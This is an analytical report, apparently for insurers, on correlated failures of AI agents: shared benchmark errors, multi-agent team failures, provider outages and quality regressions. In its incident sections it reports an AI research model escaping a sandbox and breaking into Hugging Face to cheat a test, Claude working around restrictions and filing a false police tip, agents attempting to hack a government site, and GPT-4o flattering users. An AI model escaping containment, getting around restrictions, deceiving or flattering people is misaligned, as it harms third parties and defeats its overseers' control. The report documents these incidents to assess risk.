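Goel and colleagues measured similarity between models on a scale where independent models score zero and models that always agree score one. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks.

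Part of this trend may come from the benchmarks. If an answer key is wrong, good models will all give the correct answer and be marked as making the same mistake. Accurate models also fail mostly on the trickiest questions, where they may be especially likely to pick the same wrong answer. However, Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Both teams used multiple-choice tests, and the models they tested are now well out of date.

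Joint failures can become rarer even as models' mistakes become more similar. Suppose two models' error rates each fall from 20 to 5 percent, while the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong rises from 40 to 60 percent. Joint failures fall from 8 to 3 percent of questions. However, the second model becomes a less useful backup, because it is now right on only 40 percent of the questions that the first gets wrong, down from 60 percent.

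### Problems that defeat every model

Pairwise measures like these cannot determine how often a whole group fails together, so Chen directly measured the co-failure rate, the share of tasks that every model in a group gets wrong. Chen's full group had 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from the leading models of mid-2026 to small open ones. All 67 took the two mathematics tests, 18 took the programming test, and 52 took the multiple-choice science test.

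| Test | Every model wrong | Co-failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| MATH-Hard (harder mathematics) | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science), multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0 to about 3% |
| GPQA-Diamond, written answers | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

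If 67 models failed independently, all of them would fail on only about one problem in a hundred billion billion, even if each were wrong half the time.

A model that allows for correlation gives a more informative comparison. Chen fitted a Gaussian copula to the MATH-500 results. It predicted a co-failure rate of 2.1 percent using only the average correlation, and 2.3 percent using the correlation of every pair. An insurer relying on pairwise correlations would therefore have expected every model to fail on seven or eight problems, but every model failed on 17. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the 2.1 percent prediction, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.7 to 3.4. The predicted and observed rates matched for groups of two models, but the gap between them widened as Chen added more.

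The science results depend heavily on the form of the test. If 52 models guess at random among four options, the chance that they all miss the right one is about three in ten million. A multiple-choice test of a large group therefore almost never includes a question that every model gets wrong, even if they are all guessing. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, there were ten of 79 questions that no model answered correctly. Agents usually have to decide what to do without a list of options, so tests with open answers are probably the better guide to their behaviour.

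The main weakness of the MATH-500 result is that it depends on only 17 problems. Every model will fail a problem if the answer key is wrong or the grading program can't read a correct answer. The best model in Chen's test got 83.6 percent right, which is low compared with the 97.3 percent DeepSeek reported for its R1 model on MATH-500 in early 2025, so grading may explain some of the failures. If five of the 17 problems were faulty and Chen had left them out, the co-failure rate would be about 3.7 percent, which is still above the prediction but less convincing.

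Chen's measure is also stricter than an insurer needs, because it counts only cases where all 67 models are wrong. A fault that affected 50 of them would be nearly as expensive as one that affected them all.

### Copies of one model

Most of these experiments compared different models, but accumulation risk arises mainly because many companies use the same one. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing at random, fewer than 1 percent of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used 20 different language models to rank the résumés, about 20 percent got none. If every employer used the same model for the same job description, all of them would interview the same people, and the other 75 percent would get nothing. (Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom any good method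 would reject.)

This simulation treats copies of a model as identical, but they aren't quite, because language models choose their words partly at random. The same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Chen asked one model the same questions repeatedly and found a correlation of 0.80 between its errors on different attempts. Among six different models of similar accuracy, the average correlation was 0.42. At these correlations, if each model is wrong 15 percent of the time, a second copy of the same model will fail on about 83 percent of the questions the first copy fails on, and a different model will fail on about 51 percent.

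Copies of the same model can behave much more differently because of their instructions than by chance. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran a simulated clinic in which AI agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 70.5 percent of the time. With stricter instructions, such as never to send an urgent patient elsewhere and to make the booking before ending the call, agents on the same model succeeded 95.3 percent of the time, and failures fell by more than four-fifths.

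Kim and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues (2024) found that changing a model's prompts or its degree of randomness did not make its computer code noticeably more varied. This does not necessarily conflict with the clinic result, because the clinic instructions were aimed at specific mistakes that the researchers had already seen. General differences in wording between two companies' instructions probably have much less effect. Companies that copy the same default instructions from an agent framework may not even have those differences.

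The most important difference between deployments is the tasks they receive. All of these comparisons gave the systems the same questions, but two companies' agents seldom get the same ones.

Suppose a model misreads one unusual invoice layout, and 2,000 companies use the model to pay their suppliers. If each company receives such an invoice about once every 1,000 days, the group will make about two wrong payments a day. These will look like independent accidents, and an insurer can pool them. Then a large accounting software supplier adopts the layout, and half the companies receive such an invoice on the same Monday. The insurer now has 1,000 claims from one day, although the model has not changed.

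Copies of a model therefore behave almost identically when they face the same input, and can behave almost independently when their inputs are unrelated. To estimate accumulation, an insurer needs to know what could send the same difficult input to many customers at once, such as a new tax form or a widely shared malicious email. Benchmarks can then help estimate the share of those customers' agents that would fail, which is f in the earlier formulas.

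### When agents work together

Agents can also fail together because they interact. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave software tasks either to one agent or to a team of one manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both requirements, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

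With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But on a second task, a system for recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

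The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program, tested the whole less often, and were less likely to fix dangers they found. In a statistical analysis, differences in these behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap, although the link was much weaker in the news task. Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety document for the team.

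An insurer that based its failure rates on tests of single agents could therefore underestimate the risk for every customer that uses teams of agents. This is a form of shared rate uncertainty. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test teams that mixed different models, so their results don't show how much of the problem comes from using copies of the same model.

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that work for different people, which is closer to the insurer's problem because those people could be separate policyholders. They compared teams of these agents to one agent that served everyone, in 77 scenarios where users had to share something, such as a calendar or a computing budget. They report results for one model at a time, so each team probably ran on copies of the same model.

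The teams did worse than the single agent in all four settings. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams running on Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the single agent. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, many agents stopped taking part. For the smaller model Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

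In another setting, agents placed group orders for food or travel. In at least 94 percent of completed orders, someone had sent the key request to the agent that placed the order, but the agent had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders, 73 percent succeeded with a rule that the agent must read its messages first, compared with 46 percent without the rule.

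Each of these agents was competent alone, so tests of single agents would not have revealed the problem. Unlike losses from a faulty model, the losses would affect companies whose agents share a booking system or a market, and could do so even if every company used a different model.

### From test questions to accidents

An agent's mistake leads to a claim only if the company's permissions allow the action and its checks fail to catch it. Permissions and checks differ between companies, so shared mistakes should cause fewer shared losses than the test results suggest, but none of these experiments measured how many fewer.

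The failure rates are also very different. Models fail on many benchmark questions, whereas the insurer in the earlier example expected one loss in 200,000 actions. At that rate, a researcher would need about 3.4 million tasks to see one model fail 17 times, let alone a whole group fail together. Rare mistakes may be less correlated than common ones, because many depend on odd details of one company's data. However, the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on only 0.07 percent of inputs on average, yet they failed together ten times as often as independent programs would have.

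Financial trading is one business where the same input reaches everyone at once, because all traders see the same prices and news. McClellan (2025), in *AI and Financial Fragility*, asked eight language models from the United States, Europe and China to predict stock prices, and found that their predictions were positively correlated. McClellan worries that funds using these models could all sell at the same time. This is plausible, but the experiment measured predictions, not trades. It also did not check whether the predictions were accurate, and accurate forecasts of the same price will be correlated because they are all close to the actual price.

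### What a second model can achieve

The evidence on shared errors matters when a company uses a second model to catch mistakes, or when an insurer relies on several models to spread its risk. It matters less in an outage, when a backup model from another provider only has to be available and good enough to do the work for a few hours.

A company could have two models do each task and call in a person whenever they disagree. Some aircraft use this kind of check. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much. The check fails only when both programs make the same mistake.

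The results above allow a rough estimate for AI models, although they come from different tests. If both models are wrong 15 percent of the time, the second will also be wrong on about 51 percent of the first model's errors. If they then give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, as on Helm, the check will miss about 30 percent of the first model's errors and catch the other 70 percent, but a person would have to look at about 18 percent of all tasks. With two copies of one model, the check would catch far less, because they share about 83 percent of their errors.

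Asking a second model to judge the first model's work, without doing the task itself, has another weakness. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others, and the judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the study adjusted for the marked models' accuracy. A judge is therefore most likely to approve the errors it would have made itself.

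Combining models has so far improved accuracy only slightly, and has sometimes reduced it. On MATH-500, the best single model scored 83.6 percent, while always choosing the right one of the 67 models for each question would have scored 94.8 percent. On an easier mix of questions, Chen tried four ways of predicting which model to trust, and none reliably beat using the best model for everything. Majority votes among three models did worse than the best of the three, by an average of 10 percentage points on harder questions, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When the models were about equally good, three different ones beat three attempts by the best one, but only by about 2.7 points.

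Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their job market. Employers hired the best people when they used the latest model from each company, even though those models agreed more often than randomly selected ones. So an insurer that persuaded customers to diversify into weaker models could make its losses less correlated and still pay more claims.

Variety in the models an insurer's customers use also helps less against shared mistakes than against outages. In the earlier example with ten equally popular models and independent faults, one fault reached a tenth of the deployments. Now suppose an unusual kind of input starts to arrive everywhere, and one of the ten models fails on it. If such inputs are like Chen's test questions, each of the other nine will fail on them about half the time. On average, about 56 percent of the deployments would then fail, before counting the protection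 from their own permissions and checks. That is less than the 83 percent or more expected if they all used the same model, but far more than 10 percent.

The theory of deliberately different methods suggests that a company could use an ordinary program, which is cheaper than a second language model, to compare the account number on each payment with a list of approved suppliers. An oddly laid out invoice might cause errors in several AI models, but the program never reads the invoice. The program will make its own mistakes, such as blocking a payment when a supplier really has changed banks, but there is little reason for these to coincide with the agent's.

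## The record so far: failures that reached many AI deployments at once

Test questions can show how often models make the same mistake, but not how often a shared fault reaches paying customers, how long it lasts or what it costs. Since 2025, AI companies have published detailed accounts of several such faults. Most of the faults made a service unavailable for a few hours or made its output somewhat worse for a few weeks, and no account includes a figure for customers' losses.

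### Changes in how a model behaves

The best-known case is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model in ChatGPT began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combination weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

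OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff had recognised the problem, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was therefore in full use for about four days, less than the week that Trout and colleagues mention.

OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users. They noticed the change and seemed to like it, unlike the customers in the earlier canary test example, who found their losses too late for the provider to catch the fault. OpenAI admits that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the ratings.

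Anthropic took longer to find three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to the systems that run Claude, not the model itself. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a hidden bug in the compiler that translates code for the chips, and it sometimes made Claude discard the most likely next word.

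In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three causes. The company had reduced how long the agent reasoned by default, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. To save computing, it had also set the agent's old reasoning to be deleted once, when a user returned after an hour's break, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, leaving the agent without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. A new instruction to keep answers short also made the agent's code slightly worse.

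| Fault | Introduced | Corrected | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flattery | 25 April 2025 | 29 April | 4 |
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude: discarded words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 9–18 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
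| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: short answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. This rose to 16 percent in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Agents send many requests, so a fault in a small share of requests can reach a large share of deployments. Even at 0.8 percent, if misrouting were random, a user would have a 30 percent chance of at least one bad request after only 45. (In practice the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some users had many bad answers and others had none.)

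Customers who bought the same model through another company's cloud were affected much less. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. The stray characters and discarded words affected only Anthropic's own service. Anthropic aims for the same quality everywhere, but it runs Claude on three kinds of chip that each need their own software. Two companies can therefore use the same model without facing all the same faults.

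The faults of 2026 were in the agent framework and affected Claude Code, another Anthropic agent called Cowork, and a toolkit that other developers use to build agents. Companies that sent requests directly to the same models were not affected. Users of Claude Code could have restored the longer reasoning themselves, but most kept the new default. Having their own settings makes deployers' failures more independent only if deployers change those settings.

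Most of the delay was the time it took to recognise that something was wrong. Anthropic normally releases changes to small canary groups first, but in 2025 its tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's staff in 2026 were using different versions of Claude Code from the public one, and its tests were too narrow to detect a 3 percent fall in quality. A user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed records of 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent had begun doing less research before editing code. Large customers' own records may therefore give insurers early warning.

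Faults like these would be hard to recognise in claims data. The three changes to Claude Code affected different users at different times, and Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Any claims would have arrived over several weeks and looked more like the result of a slightly higher failure rate than of a common shock.

Providers don't explain every complaint in this much detail. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, customers reported in 2026 that the model had become worse. A reply announced a fix but didn't give the cause or the number of people affected, and one user wrote that the problem was still happening.

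### Outages and a withdrawn model

Outages happen more often than these quality faults but are usually much shorter. Tomas (2026), the founder of a service that monitors status pages, counted 24 incidents at Anthropic and 14 at OpenAI in January 2026. Most involved higher error rates or slower service and ended within 30 to 60 minutes. Trout and colleagues think foundation model providers are not yet as reliable as the major cloud companies.

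Some incidents affect several of a provider's products at once. On 23 November 2026, all of Anthropic's main models, its website and its coding agent returned more errors than usual for 78 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Two days later, ChatGPT and the web version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had problems for 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). Neither was a total failure, since only some users reported problems.

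An insurance policy with an eight-hour waiting period would have paid nothing for either incident. The second incident exceeded a four-hour waiting period by 24 minutes, but it would have qualified under such a policy only if the insurer counted a higher error rate as an outage.

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called this unusual. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern time, and OpenAI reported problems at 10:43. Grok's outage was the longest, at 3 hours and 37 minutes.

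Claude and Grok are plausibly linked through a computing centre in Memphis. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI said its centre there had failed and apologised to its "compute partners". Anthropic, one of these partners, announced in May 2026 that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's contracts for Colossus 1 and its sister site cost $1.25 billion a month, according to a company filing quoted in Willison (2026).

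Nobody has confirmed that the three outages had a common cause. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem without saying where it was. OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted 34 minutes, and later recorded a second period of errors. There is little reason to connect OpenAI's outage with Memphis.

Chance alone would also produce some overlaps. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic have as many incidents every month as in January 2026, each lasting 45 minutes and unrelated to the others. Incidents at the two companies would then overlap about twice every three months. Long outages at three providers would coincide much less often. Whatever the cause in September, Claude and Grok partly depend on the same buildings, and an insurer that lists them as separate points of failure should allow for that.

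A provider can also withdraw a working model. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum's 2026 report for CyberCube, *AI Catastrophe Risk*, describes how Anthropic cancelled the release of its Mythos model in April because of fears about its hacking abilities. Anthropic released the model in June as Claude Fable 5, withdrew it three days later, and restored it on 1 July with new safeguards after several weeks of negotiation with the federal government. Laux and colleagues describe the withdrawal as the first time the US government directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model.

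The withdrawal lasted much longer than any waiting period, but customers probably lost little, because the model had been available for only three days and they could still use Anthropic's older models. If a government withdrew a model that companies had used for a year, many of them would have to test their agents on a replacement at the same time. Trout and colleagues point out that the ordinary retirement of an old model creates a similar exposure, although customers usually have time to prepare for it.

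### Frameworks, add-ons and protocols

Agents can also share weaknesses in the software around the model. Trout and colleagues mention a flaw that affected every agent in Salesforce's Agentforce product and could have leaked sensitive customer records. Leung and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that attackers could have exploited without the user clicking on anything. Both products have many business customers, who could have suffered the same kind of data theft in the same week.

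According to Trout and colleagues, security researchers have so far found most of the documented flaws before anyone exploited them on a large scale. This is encouraging, but the record is somewhat biased, because researchers normally publish the flaws they find, while criminals have good reason to keep theirs secret.

In early 2026, researchers also found malicious add-ons in the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. A malicious add-on threatens only the people who install it, not every OpenClaw user. Leung and colleagues catalogue 55 threats, ten of which concern such add-ons. They based this part of their list on a project that was still under development and expect it to change more than the rest.

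Agents from competing providers use the Model Context Protocol to connect to tools, so a weakness in the standard itself could affect almost everyone, while a flaw in one connector affects only that connector's users. As of July 2026, Trout and colleagues knew only of demonstrations, none of which had caused a major loss.

Criminals have attacked at least one framework for building AI agents. Laux and colleagues describe JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in July 2026 in which an AI agent broke into a company's systems through a flaw in the Langflow framework and encrypted a database. The flaw's number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities dates from 2025, so it had been on record for at least six months. Laux and colleagues report one encrypted database and no wave of claims, but the same flaw would have exposed any other company that had not updated the software.

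### Tendencies that every copy may share

Other incidents happen on different days at different companies, but may come from the same tendency in the model. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes one such tendency in its coding agent. When the model failed to apply an edit to a file, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again. This works if both steps succeed, but if something interrupts the agent between them, the file is lost. OpenAI planned to limit risky sequences of edits immediately and to train the behaviour out of future models.

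This is fairly good evidence of a tendency common to all copies of the model, because several users reported the same behaviour and OpenAI thought the model itself needed to change. The incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database is weaker evidence, because a single accident might be due as much to the company's permissions as to the model.

Fabricated citations are another example. According to Laux and colleagues, Deloitte Australia partially refunded the Australian government for a report costing about A$440,000 after GPT-4o invented citations, experts and a legal quotation. This is a familiar fault of language models, but the loss fell on one firm that had failed to check its work.

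Incidents at AI companies have been more alarming. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model tried to cheat on a test. It escaped from an environment without internet access, reached other OpenAI computers, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal information that would help it. Laux and colleagues report that Anthropic has admitted similar incidents with several of its models.

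Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

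These incidents suggest that models from more than one company tend to get around obstacles. They are much weaker evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same, because OpenAI and Anthropic test their models a great many times, often with harder tasks and weaker restrictions than a business would choose. To estimate that rate, an insurer would need to know how many times the models faced a similar obstacle and behaved properly. Neither Laux and colleagues' summary nor Anthropic's list of incidents provides that number.

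A tendency shared by many agents produces a different pattern of losses than a simultaneous failure does. Suppose 5,000 companies each give a coding agent 20 tasks a day, and the agent wrongly deletes something once in 100,000 tasks. Together, the companies will have about one accident a day, at a different company each time. If a new version of the model doubles the rate, they will have two a day. This is shared rate uncertainty, and the insurer can notice the increase and raise its prices.

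Something outside the model can make the accidents coincide, as the unusual invoice layout did in the earlier example. Codex's habit of deleting files appeared when an edit failed, so if an update to a popular programming tool made edits fail everywhere on the same morning, thousands of agents might start deleting files within hours.

One user's conversation with a chatbot can affect what other users see, even when nobody changes the model. In a small example from 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's early chatbot, Bing Chat, into playing an "evil" character and posted the results online. Trout and colleagues describe how Bing then found these posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out in other people's conversations.

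### What kept the harm small

Providers ended most of these faults by restoring an earlier version or setting. This can be very fast when the fault is obvious. Customers notice within seconds, for example, when a model stops answering. In the Claude incident of 23 November, Anthropic announced the cause after eight minutes and a fix after 18, although IsAIDownNow did not record normal service for another hour.

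The quality faults lasted for days or weeks because they were harder to notice. A typical one in the table lasted roughly ten days. In the earlier example, where an update raises the rate of losses tenfold across a thousand customers, ten days would produce about 2,700 losses totaling $22 million, compared with $2.2 million normally. The real faults were probably much milder than this, and programmers often review an agent's code before using it. But restoring the old version did not fix faulty code that users had already accepted.

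Frequent updates probably make faults more common, though each one ends sooner. Trout and colleagues consider rapid patching an underrated protection, because developers rebuild much of the technology every few months and an undiscovered weakness may disappear before anyone exploits it. This is a good argument about old weaknesses, but all seven faults in the table began with a change to the model or the software around it, and most of those changes were meant as improvements. Anthropic's engineers exposed the compiler fault while fixing another problem, when they removed an older workaround that had been hiding it.

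Patches also work only where someone installs them. A provider can fix a hosted model for all its customers, but companies that run their own copy of a framework have to update it themselves, which is why Langflow's flaw remained useful to criminals.

Providers usually offer several model families, such as a small fast one and a larger one that reasons for longer, and Trout and colleagues expect these to fail in different ways. The record partly supports this. Misrouting in 2025 affected only Sonnet 4, so Anthropic's other models would have been good substitutes. But stray characters appeared in the output of three models, and on 23 November 2026 errors affected every family at once because they all shared the same delivery systems.

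A backup from a different provider should protect better, and most developers of AI applications keep one ready, according to Trout and colleagues. On 3 September 2026, a company that normally used Claude would have needed its backup for almost three hours. ChatGPT would have worked for most of that time, except for 34 minutes and any overlap with OpenAI's second disruption. Grok would have been nearly useless because it failed within minutes of Claude and recovered after Claude did.

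Backups also depend on spare capacity. If thousands of companies switch providers at once, the second provider has to handle their traffic as well as its own. Developers currently make their own arrangements for spreading this traffic, and Trout and colleagues want the industry to develop standard ways of doing it.

A backup doesn't help while a fault goes unnoticed. Software that switches between providers normally reacts to error messages or long delays, but a wrong payment produces neither. A company can limit this kind of loss by dividing its work between models in advance. If it splits its payments evenly between two models, a fault in one will affect only half of them, even if nobody notices for a month. Running two models costs more than keeping a backup, and the protection is weaker if they make similar mistakes.

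Several incidents at AI companies were discovered late. According to *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026), the research group Transluce reported on 28 September that AI agents had tried to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, whose agents had used similar tactics elsewhere. The attempts apparently failed, but the report came four months after the first one. If a company took that long to notice that it had wrongly paid suppliers, they could have spent the money by then.

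### Insured losses and the missing claims

None of the published accounts of these shared faults mentions an insurance claim. Some companies may have filed claims privately, but there is no public sign of a large insured loss.

This absence suggests that businesses can absorb short outages and mild declines in quality, since Anthropic and OpenAI had 38 incidents between them in a single month and faults in Claude's answers lasted for weeks. It is much weaker evidence about an outage that lasts for days, or about a fault that makes agents send money to the wrong people for a month, because neither has happened on a large scale yet.

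The record also covers less exposure than its length in years suggests. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If spending is a fair guide to exposure and quadruples every year, all earlier years together had a third of the latest year's exposure, so the whole history of AI agents is equivalent to about 16 months at the present scale. The chance of having seen no large shared loss would still be about one in four if such losses happened once a year on average at that scale, and about 99 percent if they happened once a century.

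Under-reporting makes the record even harder to interpret. Tomas found no incidents in January 2026 on the status pages of Google Gemini, xAI and four other providers. Some of them may have had few problems that month, but companies also differ in what they choose to report. eWeek noted that Gemini users complained of failed responses on 3 September, while Google had confirmed no widespread outage.

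Public databases are inconsistent about whether an outage counts as harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. Its entry *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) classes a July 2026 outage as causing no harm under the OECD's definition. Another entry, *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026), counts the September outages as harm, but gives their date as June 2024. Using these entries to estimate how often providers fail would give the wrong answer.

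Insurance records have a similar gap. Many losses are smaller than the policyholder's retention and never reach an insurer. Others may fall under silent cover, so if an agent gives a client bad advice, the insurer might record the claim as an ordinary professional error. A hundred such claims could come from the same faulty update without anyone connecting them, unless the insurers had asked which model and version each company used.

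## Estimating exposure and the cost of one shared failure

To estimate what one faulty AI model could cost, an insurer needs to know how many of its customers use the model and what they let their agents do. Several surveys help with the first, but there is hardly any public data on the second.

### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

Trout and colleagues take their figure from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which reported that three foundation model providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments. For the firm's report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 American decision-makers at companies that already used AI. They asked what share of each company's AI work ran on each model, gave more weight to larger applications, and compared the results with published company finances. They estimated that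 Anthropic received 40 percent of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent, or 88 percent in total.

The figure therefore measures spending rather than the number of deployments. A coding agent that works all day can cost as much to run as hundreds of agents that each process a few invoices. Tully and colleagues put Anthropic's share of the coding market at 54 percent, so its share of deployments is probably lower than its share of spending.

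Much of the money also pays for software that isn't an agent. In late 2025, 16 percent of deployments at established companies and 27 percent at startups planned their own actions and adapted to the results. Most of the others followed fixed steps around a single request to a model. Such a program can still pay the wrong supplier if the model misreads an invoice, so an insurer should count it, but not as an agent.

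Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks the share of agents that depend on the same three providers, so their 80 percent figure is best read as a rough sign of concentration.

Other sources rank the providers differently. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of executives at 100 very large companies, conducted for the venture capital firm a16z. Langfuse (2025), which sells tools for building AI applications, published data from more than 20,000 organisations on its platform. The table also includes an earlier estimate from Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025).

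| Source | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Business use | 25% | 32% | 20% | 77% |
| Langfuse, September 2025 | Use on its platform | 55% | 7% | 13% | 76% |
| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | Business spending | 27% | 40% | 21% | 88% |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Large companies' spending | about 56% | – | – | – |

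Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and a16z has invested in OpenAI, and each firm found that the company it had invested in ranked first. Both firms disclose their investments, and differences between their samples may explain much of the gap between their results. For example, Wang and colleagues left out AI coding startups, and Anthropic is especially strong in coding.

### How concentrated the market is

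For an insurer with customers across the whole market, it matters less which provider is largest than how evenly the providers share the business. Suppose each provider has the same annual chance q of a total failure, the failures are independent, and each deployment uses one provider. If the providers' shares are f1, f2 and so on, the earlier approximation for correlation becomes:

r ≈ (q / p) × (f1² + f2² + f3² + …)

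The sum of squared market shares is 1 if one provider has every customer and 0.1 if ten providers have equal shares. It is about 0.28 with Tully and colleagues' figures and 0.33 with Langfuse's, ignoring the small providers. In case C, where one provider's failure hit all 10,000 deployments, the standard deviation of annual losses was $313 million. It would be about $165 million with the first set of shares and $179 million with the second. The two sets have different market leaders but imply almost the same risk.

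The three providers' combined share is a poor substitute for this calculation. If one of them had 86 percent and the other two had 1 percent each, their combined share would still be 88 percent, but the standard deviation would be about $269 million.

Many companies use several providers. Wang and colleagues found that 78 percent of the large companies they studied used OpenAI's models in regular operation and 44 percent used Anthropic's, so at least 22 percent used both. Counting models still in testing, 81 percent used three or more model families. Using several providers gives a company a backup in an outage and exposes less of its work to a flaw in any one provider's models. But it also lets one flaw reach more companies. A flaw in OpenAI's models could reach 78 percent of these companies, even though OpenAI receives only 56 percent of their spending.

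The shares also change quickly. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI's share of the business market fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in late 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent. A customer could easily change its main provider during a one-year policy.

Companies may not know which model they depend on, since they bought 76 percent of their AI applications instead of building them, according to Tully and colleagues. Buying from several vendors may add little variety in underlying models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agent products, nearly all of which relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. The index selected for well-known products and large developers, which probably favours these three model families, and it didn't weight products by number of users. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety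 entries, so an insurer often can't learn from published documents how a vendor tested its agent.

### What customers use the model for

Insurers often assess cyber risk by scanning a company's systems from outside. Laux and colleagues, writing for CyberCube, explain that a scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. It also can't show how widely the company uses the model, which other programs the model can connect to, whether a contractor set it up, or whether it has replaced staff.

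These details can greatly change the possible loss. Suppose two freight companies run the same agent on the same model. One lets the agent pay invoices of up to $500 without approval, and the other allows up to $50,000. The companies look identical in an outside scan, but the worst single payment error is a hundred times larger at the second.

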